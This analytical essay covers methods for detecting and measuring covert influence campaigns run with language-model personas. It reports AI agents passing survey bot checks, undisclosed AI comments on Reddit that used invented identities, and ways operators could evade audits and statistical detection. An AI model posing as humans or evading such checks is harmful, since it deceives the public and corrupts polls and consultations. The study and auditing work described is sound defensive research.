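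Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then seeing how many of a second catch have marks. This method, capture-recapture, can in principle estimate how many networks remain hidden. Suppose one team of investigators finds 60 networks and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The first team found 20 of the second team's 50 networks, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all networks, there must be 150, because 60 is 40% of 150. In general,

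estimated total = first team's count × second team's count / number in common

Together the teams found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different networks, which leaves 60 unseen. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimated total could easily be 40 too high or too low by chance.

The most important assumption is that the teams work independently. Suppose the first team passes on leads to 10 networks that the second would otherwise have missed. The second team now has 60 networks, 30 of them in common with the first team's 60, and the formula gives 60 × 60 / 30 = 120. The estimated number of unseen networks has fallen from 60 to 30, although the two teams together have found no additional networks.

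OpenAI and Meta share leads in practice. OpenAI began investigating No Bell after a lead from Meta, and Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts after reviewing information from OpenAI. The Burke Institute is also the only network that clearly appears both among the twelve in Meta's August report and among the nine 2026 operations from OpenAI described above. The formula then gives 12 × 9 / 1 = 108 networks. But that match came from a shared lead, and without it the overlap is zero and the formula gives no estimate. An independent match would be more useful. X appears to have suspended accounts connected with Tech and Tariffs without OpenAI's help, but a single match is far too little for an estimate.

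Companies should keep sharing leads, even if stopping would improve the statistics, because sharing helps them remove networks. They could record where each lead came from so that analysts can leave out matches that depended on a tip. They would also have to agree on what counts as one network. Meta now treats campaigns by the people behind Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation, as several networks, while another company might count them as one.

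Teams that never communicate can still produce too low an estimate if they find the same easy cases. Suppose each team finds half of 100 careless networks and a tenth of 100 careful ones. Each team then has 60 networks, and on average they share 26, so the formula gives 138 instead of 200. Specialisation has the opposite effect, because teams that watch different platforms will share few networks even if they have found most of what exists. With an overlap of 5 instead of 20, the original example would give 600 networks.

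Operations that neither team could catch do not affect the estimate. An operator might run its own model, keep its devices separate and place its personas in a forum that neither team watches. If 500 such networks existed alongside the 150 in the first example, the teams would still find 60 and 50, with 20 in common, and estimate a total of 150.

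## Whether influence on a population can itself be measured

Counting networks of accounts misses operators that investigators cannot detect. Measuring a campaign's effects might reveal it even if its accounts stay hidden, because a campaign that matters has to change something in the public or in government.

### Opinions, perceived opinion and decisions

Suppose 40% of a town's residents support a new bypass. A campaign by LLM personas might persuade some of the others and raise support to 45%. It might leave support at 40% but convince residents that most of their neighbours want the road, which could discourage opponents from speaking up. Or it might persuade three councillors, who then approve the bypass although nobody else has changed their mind. These are effects on opinions, on perceived opinion and on a decision, and each can occur without the others.

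Pollsters can ask people what they think and what they believe others think. Measuring a campaign's effect on a decision is harder, because the observer needs to know what officials would have decided without it. A Southern California air regulator voted down limits on gas heaters in 2025 after an AI-assisted comment campaign, but nobody could observe how it would have voted otherwise.

Platforms mostly report exposure (how often a post appeared to someone) and engagement (how many likes, replies and reposts it received). Neither measures any of the three effects. Someone may view a post without believing it, a reply may be an insult, and a repost may come from someone who already agreed. The Breakout Scale has the same limit because it tracks where a message spreads.

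*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* measures how well coordinated accounts spread messages. It divides the number of ordinary accounts that reposted directly from them by the most that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from the best positions in the chain of reposts. In tweets about the 2019 British election, the coordinated accounts in larger chains often achieved only about 10% of that maximum. In chains reconstructed from state-backed operations, most came close to it. The two results are not directly comparable, because the British accounts were classed as coordinated only for behaving alike and may have been genuine. Even a perfect score would show only that a message spread well, not whether it influenced the people who saw it.

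### What a poll can detect

Suppose support for a policy is close to 50%, and an observer compares a poll from before a campaign with another from after it. If each poll has *n* randomly chosen respondents, the difference between the two results has a standard error of √(0.5/*n*). To limit false alarms to 5%, the observer counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a real shift of size *d* to pass that cut-off 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This gives

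*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / *d*²

| Shift in opinion | Respondents needed in each poll |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 3 points | 4,400 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 |

Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect a shift in opinion only if it is about six points or more. Interviewing the same people twice requires a smaller sample, because most of them give the same answer both times. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.9, detecting a one-point shift takes about 3,900 people, compared with 39,000 in each of two separate polls.

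Neither design shows what caused the shift, because prices, speeches and news stories can also move opinion by a point. To attribute the shift to a campaign, the observer needs a similar group of people whom the campaign did not reach, preferably chosen at random, which a covert operator has no reason to provide.

### When the respondents are machines

The formula also assumes that the respondents are people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to complete online surveys as an invented person. It remembers its earlier answers, takes a realistic time to read each question and makes typing mistakes that suit its supposed education. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. When instructed to favour the Republicans, it still reported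 its assigned party affiliation, but its support for the Republican candidate in 2028 rose from 38% to 97%.

Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 such agents to a poll would have changed which candidate led. For example, if 1,500 people split 765 to 735, adding 30 agents who favor the trailing candidate would produce a tie. That candidate's share would rise from 49% to 50%, which is less than the 1.3 points or so that chance alone typically moves a share in a poll of this size. A larger poll would not help if agents made up the same share of it.

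In this way, an operator could change what the public believes about itself without persuading anyone. However, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than staying in a survey company's panel, where an agent needs a credible account history and has to pass checks on its device. They also distinguish autonomous agents from people who use a chatbot to help with their answers. One coauthor works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound because Westwood showed only what an agent can do once it has a survey to complete.

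Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents in real survey panels. They tried 12 tests on agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and selected the five that best separated the two. One of these measures typing rhythm, and another hides an instruction in transparent text that only software reads. Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. If the tests catch every agent, the Rogan–Gladen correction for false positives puts the share of agents on those two platforms at about 4% and 40%. Prolific's rate is too close to the in-person rate to show that any agents were present, and some of the people flagged elsewhere may have pasted in text rather than used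 an agent.

A study funded by Prolific found less contamination. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check Prolific's detection tool. Still, both studies suggest that contamination depends heavily on the supplier. Open surveys may be more contaminated than panels. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an open survey that jumped from 32 responses to 2,334 in its fourth week, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

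Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. The tests never caught it, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues find this reassuring. The loss should deter people who want the payment, but it would not deter an operator who wants to change the result, since 30 such agents would cost about $187 per poll, plus the cost of getting them into the panel. Westwood thinks that polls that select people by home address are probably immune, because an operator cannot volunteer for them.

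### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

The best evidence about a real covert campaign concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that posed as Americans on Twitter before the 2016 presidential election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the election campaign and collected the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. They checked whether users potentially exposed to more of the agency's posts had moved further towards Donald Trump.

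The study found no sign that exposure affected voting for Trump. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. Exposure also had no meaningful relationship with people's positions on eight issues.

Judging by exposure alone would greatly overstate the influence of the Russian posts. Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures. Strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading, saw about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did. In the final month, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

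This is good evidence against a large effect on opinions, but it does not rule out a small one that mattered. Trump won the three states that decided the election by less than 0.8 points each, which is about the upper end of the interval. Exposure to the posts was not random, so another influence on the heavily exposed users could have masked the posts' effect. The estimate also depends on a small group, since 1% of 1,496 is only 15 people. The study covers only Twitter posts. Eady and colleagues point out that a foreign campaign may succeed by provoking a domestic reaction to the interference, which could change people's trust in an election even if the posts persuaded nobody.

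### What chatbots can do in an experiment

Experiments can establish a cause because researchers decide at random who receives a message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults and had language models argue with them about political issues. On a scale from 0 to 100, a conversation moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group. The models were more persuasive when they filled their arguments with factual claims, but those claims then tended to be less accurate. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

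Most covert campaigns use posts and comments, which are closer to a written message than to a conversation. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than a 200-word message from the same model, so the message alone must have moved them about seven points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the Hackenburg experiments were far larger. A month after one of the Hackenburg experiments, 36–42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

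In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the resulting shift in opinion persisted weeks later.

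Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. A covert persona might do better, because people who recognise an attempt at persuasion can discount it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* supports this with an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's beliefs about economics. But researchers pay participants to read, and conversations in the British experiments averaged nine minutes, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may look at a persona's post for two seconds. These experiments therefore measure how much a message can persuade people who attend to it, and a real campaign's effect also depends on how many people do.

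Persuading people to act is different from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, the chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did.

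A campaign could therefore fill a petition or a consultation without changing poll results. If an operator persuaded 10,000 sympathisers to talk to a chatbot and the larger effect held, about 2,000 more of them would sign, although people who were not paid to take part might well be less responsive. Every signature would come from a real person expressing a sincere view.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

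Researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasion on users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview, who did not know they were taking part. Users there post an opinion for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team's accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some accounts claimed false identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

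The team posted the comments for about four months, and the moderators found out only when the team told them. A draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that no user had suspected AI and that the team's comments earned deltas three to six times as often as those of human users. Reddit later said that its own systems had detected many of the accounts.

The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's users in April 2025. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, its users had not consented, and the personas' comments used invented traumatic experiences to win arguments. The team replied that disclosure would have made the experiment unrealistic and that it had checked every comment for harm. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the complaint, the university formally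 warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

The experiment is the most direct evidence that covert AI comments can change individual opinions on a live platform. However, people come to r/changemyview to have their views challenged, which makes them easier to persuade than most. The comparison with human users is also weak, because those users chose which posts to answer. The researchers could count changed views only because the forum asks users to announce them, and on an ordinary forum the same comments might have changed just as many without leaving any record.

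### Adding opposing agents to a simulated debate

Simulations can cover a whole debate, which no experiment on real people has done. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models play 200 people, using opinions real Reddit users had expressed. They then added 80 agents that always argued against the initial majority, and ran the debate for 50 rounds.

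| Topic | Position of the added agents | Simulated people who shared it without the agents | Simulated people who shared it with the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | For | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

He and colleagues conclude that such agents make collective beliefs "programmable", but that would require knowing the effect in advance. The same 80 agents moved opinion by 33 points on capitalism and by half a point on feminism. The researchers attribute this difference to the strength of the original consensus, but the stronger majority shifted more. Without the agents, 89% of the simulated people favoured capitalism and 80% favoured feminism.

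The number of agents mattered less than how many people saw them. On abortion, adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect. But in a smaller debate with 50 simulated people and one agent, the opposing share rose from 10% when nobody saw the agent's posts to 43% when everybody did. The effect also depended on how long the agents stayed. When 80 agents withdrew after 10 rounds, opinion almost returned to where it would have been without them, but when they withdrew after 30, an effect of 5.5 points remained at the end. An observer who arrived after the later withdrawal would have seen the changed opinions but not the agents that had changed them.

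These sizes cannot be applied to real debates, because the simulated people are language models, which may yield to an argument or a majority more easily than humans do. He and colleagues also measured beliefs by the positions the simulated people took in their posts. A real person who feels outnumbered may write something agreeable, or nothing, without changing their mind.

### Must large influence leave a trace?

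If the effect of a covert campaign is so hard to measure, an observer might still hope that any campaign with a large effect would give itself away. The argument has four premises:

1. Moving a population takes many messages.
2. The messages of one campaign push in the same direction.
3. A shared direction makes the messages statistically dependent.
4. Enough dependence is detectable.

If all four hold, a campaign that escapes detection must be too small to matter much.

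The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support the premise that influence takes large numbers, at least for opinions. If a conversation moves a person by 9.4 points, moving a population's average by one point requires talking to about 11% of the population. In a country with 50 million adults, that is 5.3 million conversations. At about seven turns each, the operator's models would have to write about 37 million messages. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, a one-point shift at that time would require conversations with about 13 million people.

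Changing a decision or how people perceive public opinion can take far fewer messages than mass persuasion. One comment can convince a regulator, and a campaign with only one message has no dependence between messages to detect. The 30 agents that erase a two-point lead in a poll submit only 30 questionnaires. Even mass persuasion may need few messages if a platform shows them widely. In 2016, 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in people's feeds. Counting messages can therefore miss a campaign that would be obvious from the number of people who saw each one.

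A campaign can push opinion in more than one direction. Researchers and American investigators believe that the Internet Research Agency wanted to deepen political divisions as well as help Trump. An operator who wants to deepen divisions can argue for both sides, so that average opinion does not move and the messages show no overall slant. The accounts may still share other habits, but an observer would have to know which to look for.

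Genuine movements make the other two premises harder to defend. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 comments support a proposal. All the commenters might be real, with 60% in support, or 8,000 real people might be evenly divided while 2,000 personas all support it. The totals are the same in both cases, so agreement among comments is evidence of dependence only if the observer already knows how real commenters would have divided. Observers can also compare links, wording and timing, but genuine campaigns produce dependence in these too, and null models account for only some of it.

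An operator can also hide a campaign by spreading it over time, because the imbalance that chance produces grows as ordinary posts accumulate. Suppose a forum receives a million independent posts a month, each equally likely to support either of two sides. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 1,000 posts between the sides. If an operator adds 3,000 posts to one side in a single month, the added imbalance is about three times that size. Over 25 months, chance typically produces a difference of about 5,000 posts, so the same 3,000 posts spread over that period would be hard to distinguish from chance.

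Slow changes in opinion are just as hard to attribute. Suppose events move support for a policy up or down at random by about half a point a month. Over two years, these movements typically add up to a change of about 2.4 points, so an extra point from a campaign would not stand out, even if polls were perfectly accurate. If the campaign kept adding one point every two years, it would take more than 90 years for its total effect to reach 2.8 times the typical random movement, the standard used for the two polls. A campaign that shifted support by one point within a month would stand out much more, because its effect would be twice the typical movement for a month, but it would still fall short of that standard.

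All these comparisons need a baseline that the operator has not influenced. If a campaign was already running before the first poll, a second poll measures only the influence the campaign has added since the first. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, suggest watching for answers that become more alike, because many copies of a few models vary less than people do. This could reveal a survey answered largely by agents, but 30 agents among 1,500 respondents would barely change the variety of answers. The observer would also need to know how varied the answers were before any agents arrived.

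Verifying respondents' identities can keep agents out of a poll. As Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn, it may also keep out undocumented workers, political minorities and others who have reason to avoid a register, and so replace one bias with another. Verification also does not restore the opinions people held before the campaign. If personas have persuaded 5% of a town to support the bypass, a perfectly verified poll will correctly count those residents as supporters.

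## Checking whether the participants in a consultation are real

Officials who run a consultation can often contact the people who took part, though they cannot choose them as a pollster can. Many commenters leave a name and an email address, so an official can ask them whether they sent the comment. Public bodies rarely do this. When they suspect fake comments, they mostly look at technical records, as the British health department did in 2023.

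### 90,835 responses without any text

In October 2023 the British government asked the public about phasing out tobacco sales and restricting vapes. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). The Department of Health and Social Care attributed 90,835 of them to bots and analysed the other 27,921. The data in the flagged responses did not match the path a person would follow when filling in the form by hand, and many were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a small number of IP addresses. Organisers can detect this second pattern only if they collect IP addresses, which the department added to the consultation's privacy notice four days after opening, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023).

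Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore obtained more details through a freedom-of-information request and published them in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) summarises their findings. None of the flagged responses used any of the form's 27 free-text boxes. All but two answered only three questions, and over 99.9% opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. Without the flagged responses, 79.6% supported them.

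Maani and Gilmore could not check the flagging because the department refused to release the technical data, citing exemptions for national security and law enforcement. But the published figures show how large an error would change the result. If all 27,921 remaining respondents answered the question, about 22,200 supported the restrictions and 5,700 did not. Opponents would be in the majority only if more than 16,500 of the flagged responses (18%) came from real people.

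The department inferred fraud from automation, but a campaign's website might have submitted the same three answers from its own server for every vaper who clicked a button. No published evidence rules this out. The size of the surge does not prove fraud either, since organised campaigns accounted for 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging.

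Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, and The Guardian both attributed the responses to AI bots, which goes further than the evidence. Maani and Gilmore do not say what technology produced the responses or who sent them, and a short script can tick three boxes without any AI.

### Five replies in California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, Southern California's air regulator, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that sells software for advocacy campaigns. Items on the board's agenda usually attract fewer than ten comments, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation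 carried by Government Technology.

One message thanked the regulator's own executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written, and several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the named people and five replied. Two confirmed their comments, and three said they knew nothing about them. The regulator decided that five replies were too few to judge the whole batch.

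CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform, but its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign. He says it contacted more than half a million people from its database, which would mean about one message for every 25 people contacted. At that rate, the volume alone does not show that anyone invented the senders. But even if the company did not use AI, the named people may not have agreed to send the messages.

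Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. The vote was 7–5, so even a small influence on one or two members could have decided it.

Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Takemura describes two county commissioners in North Carolina who replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, which CiviClick's platform had produced. They found that the supposed senders had not written to them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that the air regulator had received through another company's platform. Such cases show that somebody used people's names without their knowledge, but they are little help in estimating how often this happens, because journalists and officials hear mainly from people who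 object.

### Fake comments before ChatGPT

The largest known case dates from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general's office concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, produced about 8.5 million of them. It hired firms to sign up supporters, but nearly all of those firms made up the supporters' consent, attaching real people's names to comments those people had never seen. One 19-year-old student sent about 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

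A survey of the named people would have given very different results for the two sides. Many of the people whose names the firms had used could have answered and denied taking part. The student's commenters did not exist, so most inquiries would have gone unanswered.

Two years later Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested whether comments written by a language model could pass as human in such a process. Idaho had proposed changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, and Weiss used a fine-tuned version of GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on the plan. A program submitted them to the federal comment website within a few days, and they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments received. People Weiss asked to tell the generated comments from human ones did no better than guessing. Weiss then informed the agency and withdrew the comments. Even in 2019, with a model far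 weaker than today's, writing quality was little help in telling whether a person had written a short comment.

Even the displayed comment counts have been unreliable. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that totals on regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, did not always match the number of comments submitted. Until a fix in September 2026, the site's count could also be inflated.

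### Asking a random sample

The Californian regulator's approach was sound, but it got too few answers for a precise estimate. If three of five randomly chosen commenters deny writing their comments, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all commenters who would do so runs from about 15% to 95%. If the true share were 15%, three or more denials in five would occur only about once in forty tries, and if it were 95%, three or fewer would be equally rare.

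A useful audit would begin by numbering all the comments and letting a computer choose some at random. Picking the suspicious ones would exaggerate the problem. Staff would then send each named person a copy of the comment and ask whether they sent it or allowed somebody else to. If *n* people answer and a share *p* of them deny it, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin is widest when *p* is one half.

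| Answers from a random sample | Margin of error at most |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points |
| 400 | 5 points |
| 1,070 | 3 points |
| 9,600 | 1 point |

Four hundred answers are about as informative about 20 million comments as about 20,000, so a regulator could have audited the net-neutrality docket with a few hundred letters if everyone had answered. To correct the balance of opinion, it would need 400 answers from each side. Suppose 10,000 comments oppose a rule and 5,000 support it, and 40% of the opponents but only 4% of the supporters deny taking part. The corrected totals are 6,000 and 4,800, with a margin of error of about 500 on the first figure, so opponents are still ahead, but by much less than two to one.

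The limits that total variation distance places on text detection do not apply to this audit, because it doesn't use the text. Better language models therefore do not make it less accurate. The auditor asks named people whether they took part, and a person in Riverside knows whether they wrote to the air regulator, however human the letter sounds. The same question works for ticked boxes, and a citizen who had a chatbot draft a sincere comment can truthfully say yes.

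Genuine commenters may wrongly deny taking part, for example because they clicked a campaign's button months ago and forgot. If 3% of them do, the audit has a false-positive rate of 3%, and personas that make up 1% of the comments would be hard to find. The audit is therefore best at measuring large-scale abuse. Asking people soon after submission and including a copy of the comment should reduce these false denials.

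GAO (2019) has run an audit of this kind. In June 2019, it announced an email survey of more than 10,000 people listed as having commented on federal rules. The survey covered proposals that ten agencies made between 2013 and 2017, according to FedScoop. MeriTalk reports that, depending on the agency, 5% to 30% said they had not made the comment and 48% to 87% confirmed it. Some of the rules were six years old by then, so forgetting might explain much of the 5%, but it is a less convincing explanation for 30%.

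At eight of the ten agencies, most comments had no email address, so the survey could not reach the people who submitted them. If 40% of an agency's comments have an address and a tenth of those are unauthorised, the survey identifies 4% of all comments as unauthorised. The true figure could be as high as 64%, because the survey did not cover the remaining 60%.

### People who do not reply

Silence causes the same difficulty among people whom the agency does contact. Suppose it writes to 400 commenters, 100 reply, and 60 of them deny taking part. It would be tempting to report 60%, give or take ten points. But the 300 who did not answer might all have written their comments, in which case the share is 60 out of 400, or 15%. They might equally all be fakes, which would make it 360 out of 400, or 90%. In general,

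lowest possible share = denials / people contacted

highest possible share = (denials + people who did not reply) / people contacted

The gap between the two equals the share of people who did not reply. Contacting 4,000 people instead of 400 leaves the gap unchanged if three-quarters of them still ignore the letter. Only a higher response rate narrows it. The table shows this for an audit in which 60% of those who reply deny taking part.

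| Replies from 400 people | Denials | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 15% | 90% |
| 200 | 120 | 30% | 80% |
| 320 | 192 | 48% | 68% |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 60% |

These limits apply only to the 400 people contacted, and extending them to all commenters adds a few percentage points of sampling error at each end. In the air regulator's case, three of 172 people denied commenting and 167 did not reply, so the share who had not commented is between 2% and 99%.

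An analyst could narrow the range by assuming that people who didn't reply resemble those who did, but there are good reasons to doubt this. Invented people without working addresses never reply, which raises the share of fakes among those who are silent. People whose names were misused may have the opposite effect, because they may be angry and so more likely to answer than people who wrote a routine comment. Many people also ignore unexpected emails asking them to confirm personal details, as they are often told to do.

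A better remedy is to try much harder to reach a random sample of the silent group, by telephone, letter or a visit. Suppose staff pick 60 of the 300 at random and speak to all of them, and 20 deny taking part. This suggests that a third of the silent group, about 100 people, would deny it. Adding the 60 earlier denials gives 160 of 400, or 40%, with a margin of about nine points. If staff can't reach 12 of the 60, a fifth of the silent group remains unexplained. The gap between the limits is then 15 points, down from 75.

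The agency could also write to people who certainly took part, such as those who spoke at a hearing, to learn how often genuine participants answer. If 20% of them confirm that they took part, but only 1% of the people named in a suspicious batch do, most of that batch is probably not genuine. Two of the 172 people in California confirmed their comments, which is about 1%, but nobody measured the rate among known participants. People who attend hearings may also be more willing to answer than people who clicked a link, so the best comparison would be with an earlier email campaign known to be genuine.

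### What the audit can miss

An operator who expects the audit can prepare for it. Anyone who owns an internet domain can create thousands of email addresses at almost no extra cost, and a language model can answer yes to an official's inquiry, so that the persona counts as a confirmed citizen. An inquiry by post is harder to answer, because the operator needs to collect mail at a separate address for each persona. An official could print a code on each letter and ask the recipient to enter it online. The agency has to pay only for letters to the sample, but an operator who doesn't know which personas will be in the sample has to supply working addresses for all of them.

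Bought or steered consent is harder to deal with because the person exists and did take part. In Ireland, the health department received complaints that a vaping company had offered customers vouchers and discounts for submissions to a public consultation that opened in late 2023. The Irish Times (2024) reports that some people also said shop staff had submitted answers on their behalf without telling them in advance what the answers were. An audit could uncover the second practice, but customers who took a voucher and sent in their own answers would truthfully confirm them, and some probably believed what they wrote.

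The European Union's 2026 consultation on tobacco rules attracted over 80,000 responses in a month, whereas 97% of such consultations receive fewer than 1,000. The Dutch media organisations NOS and Pointer ran about 65,000 of the responses through Pangram, an AI-text detector. NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company’s* (2026) reports that 35% were very probably written entirely by machine, while DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* gives a figure of about 30%. Among 786 responses from the Netherlands, the share was 71%.

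The investigators traced much of the Dutch text to a tool that the tobacco company Philip Morris had advertised on posters in tobacco shops. Customers scanned a code and answered multiple-choice questions, and the tool wrote a personal-sounding response for them to submit. Eleven of the twelve "important aspects" on offer led to arguments against stricter rules. The investigators linked 370 responses to the tool with high confidence, and six of these supported tighter regulation. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), by the campaign group National Committee Against Smoking, reports that in at least 50 cases the tool added arguments that the user had not selected. Philip Morris denies steering anyone and says that it used AI to make the texts readable. Synhaeve's Dutch parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (2026), says that other manufacturers,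 including British American Tobacco, used similar tools.

If the European Commission had asked these people whether they had sent their responses, most would presumably have said yes. The audit would therefore have missed the shared origin of the texts, which the text detector found because Philip Morris made no serious attempt to disguise it. Auditors can detect more such cases by also asking which arguments in the response the person agrees with, who suggested taking part, and whether anyone offered a reward. A smoker might oppose a ban on flavours but never have heard the claim, made in their own response, that it would backfire. That smoker is a real participant whose response only partly reflects their views, and a simple count of real and fake responses cannot record this.

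The audit cannot check anonymous comments. The Irish department had collected no identifying information, so it could not identify any response as fraudulent, and it took respondents at their word when they said they lived in Ireland. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* explains that American law does not require commenters to give a name, email or address. Some people have good reason to withhold these details, such as an employee who describes a danger at work, and requiring proof of identity would keep some of them out. An agency could instead keep anonymous comments but report them separately, so that readers know which totals it has been able to check.

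### Counting comments or weighing arguments

Many officials and lawyers would say this checking is irrelevant because a consultation is not a vote. When the FCC repealed net neutrality, it said it had not relied on comments without substance. On this view, an agency should read for arguments and evidence, answer each significant point once, and ignore how many people made it, because an argument's merit doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote it or how often it is repeated. Weiss's 1,001 comments would then have mattered only if they contained a point that nobody else had raised.

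For technical questions this seems right, and it removes much of the operator's reward for volume. One difficulty, though, is that the people who decide may count responses anyway. The South Coast board consists of elected officials and appointees, and Matt Klink, the consultant who organised the campaign, publicly credited the tens of thousands of emails with helping to turn the tide. The British government published the percentage for and against each proposal. If politicians and newspapers will quote the totals, an agency that declines to check them leaves false ones uncorrected.

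Comments often contain testimony as well as arguments. "Gas heaters emit nitrogen oxides" is true or false no matter who writes it, but "My mother's new heat pump failed twice last winter" is evidence only if the mother and the heat pump exist. Forty such reports suggest a fault only if they come from forty households, and language models can produce any number of varied, plausible ones. An agency that ignores how many comments take each side but believes personal accounts would still need to check who sent them, especially the few that might change its decision.

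The source of an argument can also matter legally. A World Health Organization treaty obliges Britain to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's interests. In the vaping consultation, the government summarised the views of the 307 respondents who disclosed links to the industry but did not consider those views when it set policy. An operator who submits responses from invented citizens can evade such a rule, and officials will not detect this by reading the arguments more carefully.

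A stronger objection to counting is that even a list of responses with no fakes on it does not represent the public, because people choose whether to answer a consultation. In the Irish consultation, 90% of the members of the public who responded were vapers, and most respondents opposed restrictions on flavours. The health minister nevertheless cited "strong public support" for further action and announced new laws. An audit could have shown how many of the 15,821 responses came from willing participants, but finding out what the Irish public thought about flavours would have required a poll.

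## Auditing platforms and AI companies

A council can write to the people who answered its consultation, but on social media only the platform knows how to reach an account's owner. Only an AI company can see what its customers asked its models to write. To measure machine participation on social media, outsiders need a right to the companies' data, a way to test the companies without it, or a scheme that the companies agree to run.

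### Random samples of accounts

Outside researchers could estimate the share of accounts that are fake by examining a random sample, using records that platforms normally keep private, such as each account's connections, devices and registration details. If they examine 2,000 accounts from a political debate and find that 1% are fake, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points.

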